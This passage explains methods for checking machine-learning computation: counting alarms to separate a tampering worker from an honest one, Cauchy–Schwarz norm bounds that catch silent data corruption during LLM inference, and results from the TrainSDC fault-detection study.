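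As with random audits, repeated checks can expose a worker who tampers often, even if honest workers sometimes trigger alarms too. Suppose a check flags 1% of an honest worker's activations and 20% of a dishonest worker's. A single alarm is weak evidence, but over 1,000 requests the honest worker would trigger about 10 alarms and the dishonest one about 200. If the two workers receive similar requests, the verifier can tell them apart by counting alarms.

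### Catching crude faults

Hardware faults aren't deliberately disguised, and some produce values far outside any plausible range. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of weights multiplied by activations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the magnitude of a correct entry is at most the norm of those weights times the norm of those activations, apart from rounding.

For example, the weights (3, 4) have norm 5 and the activations (6, −8) have norm 10, so their dot product must lie between −50 and 50. The correct result is 18 − 32 = −14. One flipped bit in the exponent can turn −14 into −3,584, which is outside that range. An error that produced 14 would go undetected. The limit is computed from the inputs, not past prompts, so an unusual prompt doesn't cause false alarms. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) evaluates such limits as a low-overhead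 way to find silent data corruption while a model is serving requests.

*TrainSDC* (2026) runs two lightweight checks and replays a training step before updating the weights if either check raises an alarm. One check recomputes part of the attention computation, so the system still does some recomputation. In 1,628 fault-free steps on two small models, there was one false alarm (0.061%), so unnecessary replays add almost no computation.

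The checks caught large faults more often than small ones. When the researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at once, the checks caught 86% of the faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 78% in Qwen3-0.6B. When they corrupted only 10 numbers, the checks caught 43% in Llama and 41% in Qwen.
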